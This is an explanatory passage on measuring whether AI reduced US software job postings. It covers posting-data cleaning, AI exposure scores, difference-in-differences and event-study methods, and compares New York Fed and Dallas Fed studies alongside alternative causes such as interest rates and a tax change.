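Cleaning the count also means assigning each posting to the right occupation. A company that advertised for a "software developer" in 2021 may now advertise much the same job as "AI engineer", "forward deployed engineer" (someone who adapts the company's product for a particular customer) or "member of technical staff", a title common at frontier labs. If a firm posts 100 software jobs in each of two years, but calls 15 of them "AI engineer" in the second year, a dataset may count those 15 as data science jobs. Software postings then appear to fall by 15 percent, although the firm is hiring for the same work.

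Sorting jobs into occupations by title is unreliable. Work Shift describes a test in which researchers took 65,645 pairs of job titles and occupation codes from employers' public filings and gave the titles to four sorting tools. The tools picked the correct detailed occupation only 30 to 49 percent of the time. A constant error rate would barely distort a trend, but one of the tools looks for the closest match on a standard list of titles, which is unlikely to include new ones. Its errors would therefore increase as employers renamed jobs.

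If software postings fall because employers renamed the jobs, postings in neighbouring categories should rise, ideally at the same firms. This didn't happen on Indeed in the year to January 2026, when software postings rose slightly and data and analytics postings fell. To correct for changing job titles, a researcher can define a broad group of software, data and AI jobs in advance, or sort old and new postings by the tasks in the text. Both methods are imperfect because some jobs with new titles involve different work. A group broad enough to include all of them could also hide a real shift from one kind of engineer to another.

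### Why mentions of AI mislead

At the end of 2025, the number of US tech postings on Indeed that mentioned AI was about 45 percent above its February 2020 level, while the number of all tech postings was 34 percent below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. An employer that adds "familiarity with AI" to its usual advertisement moves the posting into the AI count without changing the job, so these figures alone don't show that AI jobs were replacing ordinary ones.

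*How Employers Are Talking About AI in Job Postings* (2025), by Cory Stahle of Indeed Hiring Lab, examines what employers meant by these mentions. Stahle searched several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 AI-related terms and extracted the words around each one. A topic model, a program that groups passages with similar language, found 27 themes. Stahle merged these into five categories, and each posting went into the one it matched best. About 52 percent were about building AI or using it directly, 14 percent were about AI tools the employer used for recruiting, and about a quarter had no clear theme. Stahle thinks the postings with no clear theme probably made only shallow mentions, such as "we are an AI-first company", without describing any work involving AI.

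Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* described that quarter as mentioning AI "in a performative way", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The group consists of whatever the model couldn't classify, so it may include unusual but genuine uses of AI. The 52 percent is also hard to interpret, because it combines people who build models with people who write prompts. Mentions of recruiting tools are a smaller problem for software than for fields such as food preparation, where they accounted for 95 percent of AI mentions.

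A change in the law can increase mentions of AI even when the work hasn't changed. At the start of 2026, Ontario began requiring employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in their postings when they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings mentioning AI rose from 9 percent in October 2025 to 28 percent in May 2026. The share rose in all 48 occupations, and the increase in tech was about average. In the rest of Canada, where the rule doesn't apply, the share rose from 4 to 12 percent, partly because large retailers used the same wording everywhere.

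Researchers can test how much their results depend on a loose definition. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, counted a posting as an AI job if it named at least one of 279 AI skills, then repeated their analysis of job benefits with a minimum of two and three. The results kept the same direction and roughly the same size, so they are less likely to depend on passing mentions of AI. Raising the minimum still misses AI use that the employer never writes down, such as a developer working all day with a coding agent in a job whose advertisement didn't mention AI. Schubert, who uses mentions of generative AI to measure its adoption, notes that they capture a firm's stated practices and miss informal use by employees.

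### Checks before reporting a trend

1. Calculate the number of copies per job at the start and end of the period. If it has changed, divide each count by it.
2. Repeat the calculation without staffing agencies.
3. Compare open postings with new ones, and see how long the open ones have been up.
4. Look for jumps on a single date, then repeat the calculation with only the employers present throughout.
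5. Compare the result with a source that collects postings differently, such as one that uses only employers' own websites.
6. List the job titles that have grown or shrunk most, inside the software category and next to it, and try a broader category.
7. Use one download for the whole period. With Lightcast, leave out the last two weeks, because Lightcast may still be adding postings.
8. Report the range of results. If the fall is 12 percent in one version and 2 percent in another, "postings fell by 12 percent" isn't a fair summary.

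## Deciding which postings are exposed to AI

A clean count can show that employers are advertising fewer software jobs, but not why. To find the cause, researchers usually compare occupations. If postings for software developers and roofers fall together, AI is an unlikely cause, because it can do little of a roofer's work. AI is a possible cause if only the developer postings fall. To compare hundreds of occupations this way, researchers give each one an AI exposure score, which measures how much of its work AI could do or already does, and assign that score to every posting in the occupation.

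### From tasks to a score

The usual starting point is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks workers do in each of 923 occupations. O\*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for software developers, including correcting errors in existing software and training users on new equipment. Researchers score each task and average the results, giving more weight to tasks that matter more or take more time.

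*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely used scoring rule. A rater decides whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. The task scores 1 if a chatbot such as ChatGPT could do this alone, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that O\*NET labels "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

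The table applies this rule to five of the O\*NET tasks for software developers, with invented weights and ratings.

| Task | Weight | Could a language model halve the time? | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software to correct errors | 2 | Yes, alone | 1 | 2 |
| Develop or direct software testing | 2 | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 | 1 |
| Consult customers about technical issues | 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
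| Prepare reports on project status | 1 | Yes, alone | 1 | 1 |
| Train users on new equipment | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | | 4 |

The occupation scores 4/8, or 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, so the score doesn't mean that half of all developers will lose their jobs.

The half credit for extra software greatly affects the result. Without it, the example scores 0.375, and with full credit it scores 0.625. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, the share of occupations with at least half their tasks exposed was 2 percent with no credit, 22 percent with half credit and 47 percent with full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a newer index and found that this weight determined whether it counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores. They argue that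 no data can settle the right value. The choice is especially awkward for software jobs, because coding agents are the kind of extra software that raters had to imagine in 2023.

An average can also hide how exposure is spread across tasks. In the model of Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), higher average exposure generally lowers demand for an occupation, but the effect is weaker, and may reverse, when AI takes over only a narrow set of tasks, because workers spend the time they save on their other tasks. For example, a developer who no longer has to write tests can spend more time on design, but would have no other tasks to move to if AI could do all of them.

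### What AI could do

Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from people and from GPT-4. The two agreed on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time needed for 81 percent of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance, because each answered yes for only about 15 percent. They agreed on whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software, for 82 percent of tasks, which is much further above the roughly 50 percent expected by chance. The human raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations, although they probably understood software better than nursing or law.

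These scores also describe the AI of early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers applied the same rule with three newer models, the average exposures differed by a factor of 3.6. Three recent models agreed more closely in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which used a different rule, giving occupations average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

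Old scores still put software near the top, so their age is a bigger problem for the comparison group. If an occupation scored low in 2023 but AI can now do much of its work, its postings may also be falling because of AI, and comparing software with it would understate the effect on software. Software's own score has almost no room to rise, because according to the 2023 ratings, language models could already speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations. The scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a chatbot that suggests a few lines of code from an agent that completes a day's work.

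Most scores separate physical jobs from other jobs in similar ways, but they rate the other jobs much less consistently. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 scores overall, but only about 0.4 among tasks that passed a screen for physical work. Almost any score will therefore separate developers from roofers, but the result of comparing developers with accountants could depend on which score the researcher picked. Accountants are otherwise the better comparison, because remote work and swings in office hiring affect them too.

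### What patents describe

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared O\*NET's task descriptions with the text of patents instead of relying on expert opinion. According to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Webb found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network" and extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from their titles. The more often a task's pairs appear in the patents, the higher the task scores. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* gives the totals as 16,400 patents and 8,000 pairs.

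Anyone can check why a task got its score, and patents cover technology that somebody has already developed. Webb also tested the method on earlier software and industrial robots, and occupations with high exposure to either later lost jobs and pay.

The AI scores are a poor guide to today's software jobs, though, partly because Webb published them three years before ChatGPT, when AI patents mostly covered recognising patterns and making predictions. Matching pairs of words also ignores context. For example, "Modify existing software to correct errors" contains the pair "correct" and "errors", which could match a patent for cleaning up a noisy signal. A patent for a general text generator might match nothing in the developer's list, even if the generator could write code. The method could be rerun on newer patents, but companies also release AI products without patenting them, and a patent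 doesn't show that any employer uses the invention.

### What people use Claude for

Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure in 2026, based on how people use its model Claude. A task must pass two tests to count. It needs at least 100 work-related uses in a sample of Claude traffic, and it needs a score of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. A task that passes gets

0.5 + 0.5 × the share of its use that is automated,

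where "automated" means that the user hands the task over instead of working through it with Claude. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

In the earlier example, suppose that 80 percent of Claude's use for correcting errors is automated, and 40 percent of its use for testing. Correcting errors then scores 0.9 and testing scores 0.7. Suppose also that fewer than 100 uses involve status reports. That task scores 0, even though a chatbot could easily write them. With the same weights, the occupation scores (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7)/8 = 0.4.

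Anthropic's observed exposure score is highest for computer programmers, at 75 percent. O\*NET treats programmers and software developers as separate occupations, so a posting's score can depend on which one a data company assigns it to. Observed exposure for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole is 33 percent, far below the 94 percent that raters thought feasible.

This measure tracks use rather than potential, which makes it more relevant to hiring, but it covers only one company's products. Mouchel and colleagues found that just 7.6 percent of the tasks they matched had a score above zero. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, or that people use ChatGPT or a specialist product. Lawyers, for example, often have AI services made for legal work, while Claude is especially popular for coding, so the measure probably exaggerates the gap between software and other office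 work. A developer's score could also rise because Claude had won customers from a rival, even if developers' overall use of AI stayed the same.

Observed exposure also goes out of date, partly because it includes the 2023 ratings. A task scores zero if raters thought then that AI couldn't help with it, no matter how often people use Claude for it now. Anthropic acknowledges that these ratings need updating, although tasks that raters ruled out make up only about 3 percent of Claude use so far. The usage data come from August and November 2025 (Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*), so they can't show which jobs AI was affecting in 2023. Researchers who apply them to earlier postings have to assume that the same occupations were exposed all along.

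Researchers must also decide how high a score counts as "exposed". The average occupation scores 0.08 on Anthropic's measure. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on Liberty Street Economics, uses a cut-off of 0.2 and reports similar results with other cut-offs. There was little room for a much higher one, because fewer than 10 percent of vacancies were in occupations scoring 0.4 or more. "High exposure" in such a study can therefore mean that Claude covers about a fifth of the job.

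Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure measures and found that they differed markedly. They averaged five of the measures, which makes sense for career advice but combines potential use of AI with actual use. A study of postings would do better to repeat its analysis with each score separately and report whether software postings fall relative to other jobs under every score or only some.

### Scoring each posting from its own text

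All these measures start from a fixed list of tasks, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that important technologies often change how work is done. O\*NET updates its descriptions on a rolling five-year cycle. A developer posting from 2021 and one from 2025 would normally get the same score, even if the 2025 job consisted mainly of checking code written by an agent.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored individual postings instead. They started with more than 188 million US postings that Lightcast had collected between January 2021 and June 2025. They grouped these by occupation, industry and seniority, dropped the smallest groups, and took a random 5 percent of each remaining group in every half-year, which left 9.37 million postings.

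One language model listed three to ten tasks from each advertisement. Tasks linked to specialised skills got a weight of 2, and those linked to common workplace skills got a weight of 1. A second model then rated each task with a version of the 2023 rule. A senior technical consultant's posting, for example, had eight tasks, such as building web applications and deploying software to the cloud. Seven had a weight of 2 and one had a weight of 1, for a total of 15. The second model rated tasks with a combined weight of 11 as ones where AI alone could halve the time, and tasks with a combined weight of 4 as ones where AI would need extra software to do so. The posting therefore scored (11 + 0.5 × 4)/15 = 0.87. A shop assistant's posting scored 0.07.

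Wang and colleagues' scores, averaged by occupation, closely matched those of Eloundou and colleagues. But a single score per occupation would hide differences between postings, and senior postings tended to be more exposed than junior ones. This can be consistent with the concern about entry-level jobs, because a high score doesn't have to mean replacement. AI may complement senior developers, as Westby and colleagues expect.

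Average exposure across all occupations peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. The same model rated every posting, so these changes come from the postings and not from improvements in AI.

### Different jobs or different tasks

Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, which Wang and colleagues call reallocation, or because the tasks within comparable jobs change, which they call redesign. They separated the two with a standard formula. If w is a cell's share of all postings and E is its average exposure, with 0 for the baseline year of 2021 and 1 for a later quarter, then

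change in average exposure = Σ(w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀).

The three sums measure reallocation, redesign and the interaction between them.

Suppose that in 2021 half of all postings are for developers, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, developers make up only 40 percent of postings and their exposure is down to 0.7, while the nurses' tasks haven't changed. The average is now 0.4, and the fall of 0.1 breaks down as follows:

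- Reallocation: (−0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.06
- Redesign: 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05
- Interaction: (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01, because the redesign affects fewer postings than it would have in 2021

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, when average exposure dropped below its 2021 level. The averages in the first column cover the whole period.

| Postings | Average exposure | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
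|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.43 | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 0.38 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 0.58 | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| All | 0.40 | 52% | 39% | 9% |

Reallocation accounted for the largest share of the change in every group, especially senior jobs. Wang and colleagues emphasise that junior jobs changed through a broader mix, but this is only because the interaction between reallocation and redesign was large. Redesign alone accounted for a smaller share of the change for junior jobs than for senior ones. The interaction came mostly from cells where junior postings became more common as their exposure fell, or less common as it rose.

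Wang and colleagues calculated each percentage from the sizes of the parts, ignoring their signs, so the percentages are not shares of the decline. In the example, the interaction would count for 8 percent of the total even though it made the decline smaller. Average exposure fell by only about 4 percent, from 0.404 before the arrival of ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards.

Lightcast assigns seniority from the wording of the advertisement, not from years of experience. It labels a posting junior or senior only if the text clearly describes the job that way, and everything else counts as intermediate. The intermediate group makes up 87 percent of the sample and must include many entry-level jobs not advertised as such.

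There are also good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Reallocation began lowering exposure among senior postings in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Highly exposed jobs are common in finance and technology, which are sensitive to interest rates, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each sector. The redesign result hardly changed, and the reallocation result shrank but didn't disappear. Shifts between sectors therefore can't be the whole explanation, but other changes within sectors could still have contributed.

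Some of the apparent redesign may also come from changes in which employers advertise or how they write postings. Wang and colleagues compared cells rather than following the same employer's job over time. If banks that want routine programming stop advertising while banks that want system designers continue, the average developer posting in finance will describe different tasks even though no bank has redesigned a job. Employers may also have changed how they write postings, perhaps by using ChatGPT. Adding a paragraph about teamwork can lower a posting's score without changing the job. A researcher could test for this by following postings for the same role at the same firm and checking whether tasks that disappear from the postings also disappear from the work.

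### Using both kinds of score

Despite these doubts, the results show how much a fixed score can miss. Suppose an employer posts 100 developer jobs in 2021 and another 100 in 2025, but by then has given most routine coding to an agent and rewritten the advertisements around design, review and talking to customers. A study using occupational scores would find no change, while the average score from the text might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The employer would have responded to AI without posting fewer jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute about two-fifths of the movement in exposure since mid-2023 to redesign, and a study with fixed scores would have missed all of that portion. They don't report a separate figure for software, but exposure fell most in the occupations where it was highest, and within those it fell most for junior postings.

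Scores from the text can create the opposite error if researchers use them to choose which postings to count. With a cut-off of 0.7, all 100 of the employer's postings would count as exposed in 2021 and none would in 2025, even though no jobs were lost. It is safer to sort occupations into groups once, using scores based on tasks from before ChatGPT, and keep those groups for the whole study. Researchers can then track the number of postings in each group and, separately, the tasks those postings describe.

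## Separating AI from the hiring slump that began in 2022

Sorting postings by exposure to AI can reveal AI's effect only if nothing else affected the exposed occupations at the same time, and in 2022 several other things did. Software postings on Indeed peaked around late February of that year, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline, though it could still have deepened it or held back the recovery. Measuring its effect requires estimating how postings would have changed from the other causes alone.

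### What else could have cut software postings

| Cause | Date | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | Boom in 2021 and early 2022 | The biggest falls follow the biggest rises, and postings recover once the surplus staff have left |
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022 in the US | Falls begin in spring 2022, mostly in sectors that depend on outside funding |
| US tax change on software costs | Tax years from 2022, reversed for domestic work in July 2025 | US employers cut back, especially research-heavy firms short of cash, and recover after the reversal |
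| Offshoring | Gradual | US postings fall while the same firms' postings abroad rise |
| AI | Coding assistants from mid-2022, ChatGPT in November 2022, business versions in 2023 | Exposed jobs lose ground to other jobs in the same industry, increasingly so as the tools improve |

The boom in software postings is consistent with over-hiring. Gergely found that software was the only category on Indeed where postings more than doubled, though banking came close. By February 2025, software postings were about 35 percent lower than five years earlier, while postings of all kinds were up 10 percent. A correction for over-hiring could easily bring software postings back to normal, but it is less clear why it would push them so far below.

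A firm that hired too many developers in the boom can shrink without layoffs by not replacing those who leave. Suppose it grew from 40 developers to 52 and now wants 40 again. If 15 percent leave each year, it will post no developer jobs for a little over a year and a half. If only 8 percent leave, it will post none for more than three years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of ADP payroll records, found that workers of all ages have left their jobs less often since 2022, so the surplus may have taken a long time to clear. Once it clears, the firm should go back to replacing everyone who leaves, so over-hiring alone is a weaker explanation for low postings in 2026 than it was in 2023.

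Higher interest rates also fit the timing. Many software firms spend investors' money for years before they make a profit, and that money became more expensive when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates in March 2022. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses Lightcast data to show that postings in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations were in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed occupations also fell further than others in the slowdown of early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which sells AI, but other researchers using different data have also found that the decline began about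 that early. Interest rates don't explain everything, though. Gergely points out that very profitable companies such as Microsoft and Google also slowed their hiring, even though they had little need to borrow.

The tax change stopped companies from deducting research costs, which include software development, all at once in tax years beginning after 31 December 2021. They had to spread domestic costs over five years and foreign costs over fifteen, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a firm that has $1 million in revenue and pays five engineers $200,000 each. The firm breaks even, so under the old rule it had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only a tenth of those salaries in the first year, which left a taxable profit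 of $900,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate it would owe $189,000, almost one engineer's salary.

If the firm's costs stayed the same, its taxable profit would fall by $200,000 in each of the next four years and reach zero in the sixth, as deductions for earlier years' costs built up. The pressure on hiring should therefore have been greatest at the start and then eased, even without a change in the law. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic costs, starting with tax years that began after 31 December 2024. US companies must still deduct foreign costs over fifteen years, which gives them a reason to keep developers in the United States.

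Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, compared US companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, the first to face the new rule, with companies whose year ended one to three months earlier. They estimated that the rule reduced research spending by 4.5 percent on average and by 11.6 percent at the most research-intensive firms. Cuts of this size could contribute to a fall of two-thirds in software postings, because a small change in staffing can cause a much larger percentage change in postings. If a firm normally replaces 15 percent of its developers each year, a one-off staff cut of 4.5 percent removes 30 percent of that year's postings.

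Gergely's better argument against the tax change as the main cause is that software postings fell similarly in Britain and France, where most employers don't pay US tax. Gergely also argues that the rule's effect could only have appeared from early 2024. That date is too late, because the rule covered spending from 2022 and Cowx and colleagues found cuts in the first year. Some firms may have reacted late because they expected Congress to repeal the rule.

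Offshoring has no start date, which makes it the hardest of these causes to test. The falls in Britain and France don't rule it out, since firms seeking cheaper developers would probably hire elsewhere. The best test would be whether the firms that cut software postings in the United States increased them abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations using the employment of workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in jobs more exposed to AI fell relative to less exposed jobs, even among occupations that people can't do remotely, which are hard to offshore. The same happened when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so neither the tech slump nor the tax change can account for the whole pattern. But this result provides little evidence about software postings, because the test excludes software jobs. AI could be reducing the employment of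 young customer service workers while over-hiring explains most of the fall in software, or the other way round.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers usually try to remove the other causes by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

This comparison, called a difference-in-differences, removes any permanent difference between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a general slowdown. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because nobody can observe the same years without AI.

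The table shows invented posting indices for software jobs and a comparison group, both set to 100 in the last quarter before ChatGPT's release. In case A, AI reduces software postings. In case B, AI has no effect, but the software index falls five points a quarter relative to the comparison group because of a hiring slump that began earlier.

| Quarter | Comparison | Software, case A | Gap, case A | Software, case B | Gap, case B |
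|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 120 | 120 | 0 | 130 | +10 |
| 2 before | 110 | 110 | 0 | 115 | +5 |
| 1 before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 after | 95 | 85 | −10 | 90 | −5 |
| 2 after | 90 | 75 | −15 | 80 | −10 |
| 3 after | 85 | 65 | −20 | 70 | −15 |

In case A, software postings average 110 before the release and 75 after it, while the comparison group goes from 110 to 90. The estimated effect is (75 − 110) − (90 − 110) = −15. In case B, software postings go from 115 to 80, and the estimate is (80 − 115) − (90 − 110) = −15. The estimate is the same in both cases, although AI had no effect in case B.

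### Event studies and pre-trends

An event study avoids this problem by reporting the gap for every period instead of averaging the periods before and after. The gap columns in the table are a simple event study. In case A, the gap is flat until ChatGPT's release and then widens. In case B, it moves by five points every quarter, both before and after the release. The movement before the release is a pre-trend, meaning that the gap was already widening before its supposed cause.

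With hundreds of occupations, researchers estimate the gaps with a regression such as

ln Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖ(Eᵢ × Dₖₜ) + εᵢₜ.

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of postings for occupation i in quarter t, αᵢ is the occupation's usual level, γₜ captures whatever happened to all occupations in that quarter, and εᵢₜ is noise. Eᵢ is the occupation's exposure to AI. Dₖₜ is 1 when t is quarter k and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out the last quarter before the release, which is the baseline for all the others. If E is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, βₖ is the gap between the two groups in quarter k, relative to that baseline. If E is a continuous score, βₖ is the gap per unit of exposure. Because the formula uses logarithms, a β of −0.08 means roughly 8 percent fewer postings.

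A pre-trend is a good reason to doubt an estimate, but it doesn't prove that AI had no effect. In case B, the effect is zero only if the hiring bust would have continued at the same pace without AI. If the bust was about to end when ChatGPT came out, the gap would have stayed at zero without AI, and AI would have caused the later fall, which averages ten points. The posting counts are the same under both assumptions, so a researcher needs outside evidence about how long the bust would have lasted to choose between them.

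Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of treating the groups' trends as parallel when they aren't, because estimates for individual quarters can be too imprecise for a real pre-trend to be statistically significant.

### Two Federal Reserve studies that disagree

In 2026, economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks asked whether AI had caused the fall in job postings for AI-exposed occupations. Both teams used Lightcast postings and an exposure measure from Anthropic but reached opposite conclusions.

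A New York Fed study in Liberty Street Economics found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI were already falling relative to those in other occupations before 2022. The trend showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap between the two groups was stable after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved roughly in parallel. The economists concluded that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but wasn't its main cause.

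Dodini and Smith, of the Dallas Fed, compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas. For each additional 10 percentage points of exposure, postings were down about 5 percent by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent by the first quarter of 2025. They reported strong evidence that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do, and estimated that it lowered total postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

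| | New York Fed | Dallas Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 May 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Area | United States | Texas, with similar results for the whole country |
| Use of the exposure measure | Occupations scoring at least 0.2 against the rest | Continuous score |
| Comparison | Across all occupations | Within industries |
| Weights | Each occupation's vacancies in 2019 | None mentioned in the text |
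| Before ChatGPT | Gap already opening | Not discussed in the text |
| After 2023 | Gap stable | Gap grows from 5 to 8 percent per 10 points |

Although their conclusions differ, both studies found that postings for AI-exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. They disagree about whether the gap kept growing after 2023, and about whether ChatGPT is a plausible cause, given that the gap in the New York data existed before its release.

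Neither the focus on Texas nor the later publication date explains the disagreement. Dodini and Smith got similar results when they applied the same model to the whole country, and both studies cover 2024, when the Dallas gap was growing but the New York gap wasn't.

Dodini and Smith probably use a different exposure measure from the New York Fed's, although both come from Anthropic. The New York Fed's description matches the observed exposure score that Anthropic published in March 2026. Medical record specialists are among the most exposed workers by that score, at 66.7 percent according to Euronews (2026), but Dodini and Smith put a medical records technician's exposure at nearly 5 percent.

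A difference in scale alone wouldn't matter much. If every Dallas score were a tenth of the New York one, the effect per 10 points would look larger, but any pre-trend would remain. The two studies also seem to rank occupations differently. Dodini and Smith describe a 2-point fall in the automatable share of tasks at more exposed firms as nearly half the average, so the average in their data must be a little over 4 percent. Their estimates for all Texas postings, 8 percent fewer postings per 10 points of exposure and a total loss of 2.6 percent, imply a similar average of just over 3 percent. A medical records technician, at 5 percent, is therefore close to average on the Dallas measure but far above average on Anthropic's published one, where the typical occupation scores 8 percent. Unless the 5 percent is a mistake, the two studies ranked some occupations very differently. Anthropic has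 released several versions of its usage data since early 2025, and the Dallas article doesn't say which one it used.

Using a cut-off rather than a continuous score could also affect the results. The New York Fed's result holds at other cut-offs, but any cut-off treats every occupation above it alike. If only the few highest-scoring occupations kept declining relative to others after 2023, grouping them with many occupations that had stabilised could hide the decline. A continuous score would give them more influence. Neither article reports results by level of exposure, so this is a guess.

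Industry controls are the most promising explanation. The New York model adjusts for each occupation's usual level and for changes in the whole economy, but the article mentions no adjustment for industry. A technology company that froze hiring in 2022 stopped advertising for both developers and receptionists. Because exposed jobs are more common at technology companies, a comparison across the whole economy shows postings for exposed jobs falling relative to others. Dodini and Smith compare developers with receptionists in the same industry, so the freeze cancels out. Their method could therefore remove an early gap caused by the tech slump and leave a later gap that had another cause.

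Comparing occupations within the same industry can't rule out every other cause, though. If a bank hired too many developers in 2021 but the right number of tellers, its developer postings would later fall relative to its teller postings, and the comparison would show an effect of AI exposure even if AI had no effect. After a software boom, one would expect employers to have over-hired developers in particular.

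Weighting can also change the result. The New York Fed weights occupations by their 2019 vacancies, so common jobs have the most influence. Without weights, web designers in farming would count as much as developers in finance, and a few rare combinations of job and industry could largely determine the estimate.

The Dallas article is weakest on pre-trends, which matter most for the conclusion. Its text reports how far exposed postings fell after ChatGPT, but not whether they were already falling within each industry. A gap that grows from 5 to 8 percent could appear whether or not AI is the cause.

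The studies make different comparisons and use the exposure score differently, and the published material strongly suggests that the scores themselves differ. It can't show which difference produced the disagreement. Someone with a Lightcast licence could find out by rerunning the New York analysis with industry controls, then with the Dallas exposure scores, then with different weights, changing one thing at a time. If adding industry controls removes the early gap but not the later one, the Dallas interpretation becomes much more convincing.

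Even then, the result would apply to exposed occupations as a group rather than to software specifically. The New York gap began before 2022, while software postings on Indeed were still rising, so it probably came at first from losses in other exposed occupations or from fast growth in the comparison jobs. Higher interest rates can't have started the gap either, because the Federal Reserve hadn't raised them yet.

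### From a relative fall to a total

The Dallas estimate of 2.6 percent fewer postings in Texas depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the regression. A difference-in-differences regression measures how postings for exposed jobs changed relative to postings for other jobs. To turn this into a statewide loss, Dodini and Smith also need to know how AI affected postings for jobs with no exposure. The back-calculation above matches their figure only if AI had no effect on those postings.

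Suppose a bank responds to AI by advertising for 100 fewer developers and 100 more branch staff. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs widens, but the bank's total number of postings doesn't change. If AI instead leads firms to cut all kinds of hiring, the gap understates the loss. The 2.6 percent is best read as AI's total effect if unexposed jobs were unaffected.

Dodini and Smith also tracked firms that were in the data throughout. The more exposed firms cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026, and they shifted their advertising away from exposed jobs. This makes it unlikely that new firms with fewer staff caused most of the decline. The shift within firms is harder to interpret, because the study classified firms by the jobs they advertised before ChatGPT's release. A firm that happened to be hiring a team of developers then would count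 as highly exposed, and exposed jobs would probably make up a smaller share of its later postings even without AI. This could be ruled out only if firms' exposure was stable from year to year before the release.

### Testing the interest-rate explanation

A decline that began before ChatGPT's release must have had another cause, but the timing doesn't identify it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interest rates were the cause, using US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk of claiming benefits in the occupations most exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

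When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposure seemed to have a large and highly significant effect after the release. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the remaining effect was no longer significant. This resembles the false effect in case B, where a decline with another cause shows up as an effect of AI.

However, interest rates stayed well above their 2021 level for the rest of the period, which limits how well a model can separate their effect from AI's. Unemployment claims also miss graduates who never got a first job, and the data cover 22 broad occupational groups, none specific to software. The study is good evidence that leaving out interest rates can create a large false AI effect, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect.

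Swedish job postings allow a similar test. Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues examined 4.6 million advertisements from the Swedish public employment service and found that postings for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to others after the rate rise. The further fall after ChatGPT's release was not clearly different from zero. The American research tax rule is unlikely to explain the early fall, because it never applied to Swedish employers' own costs.

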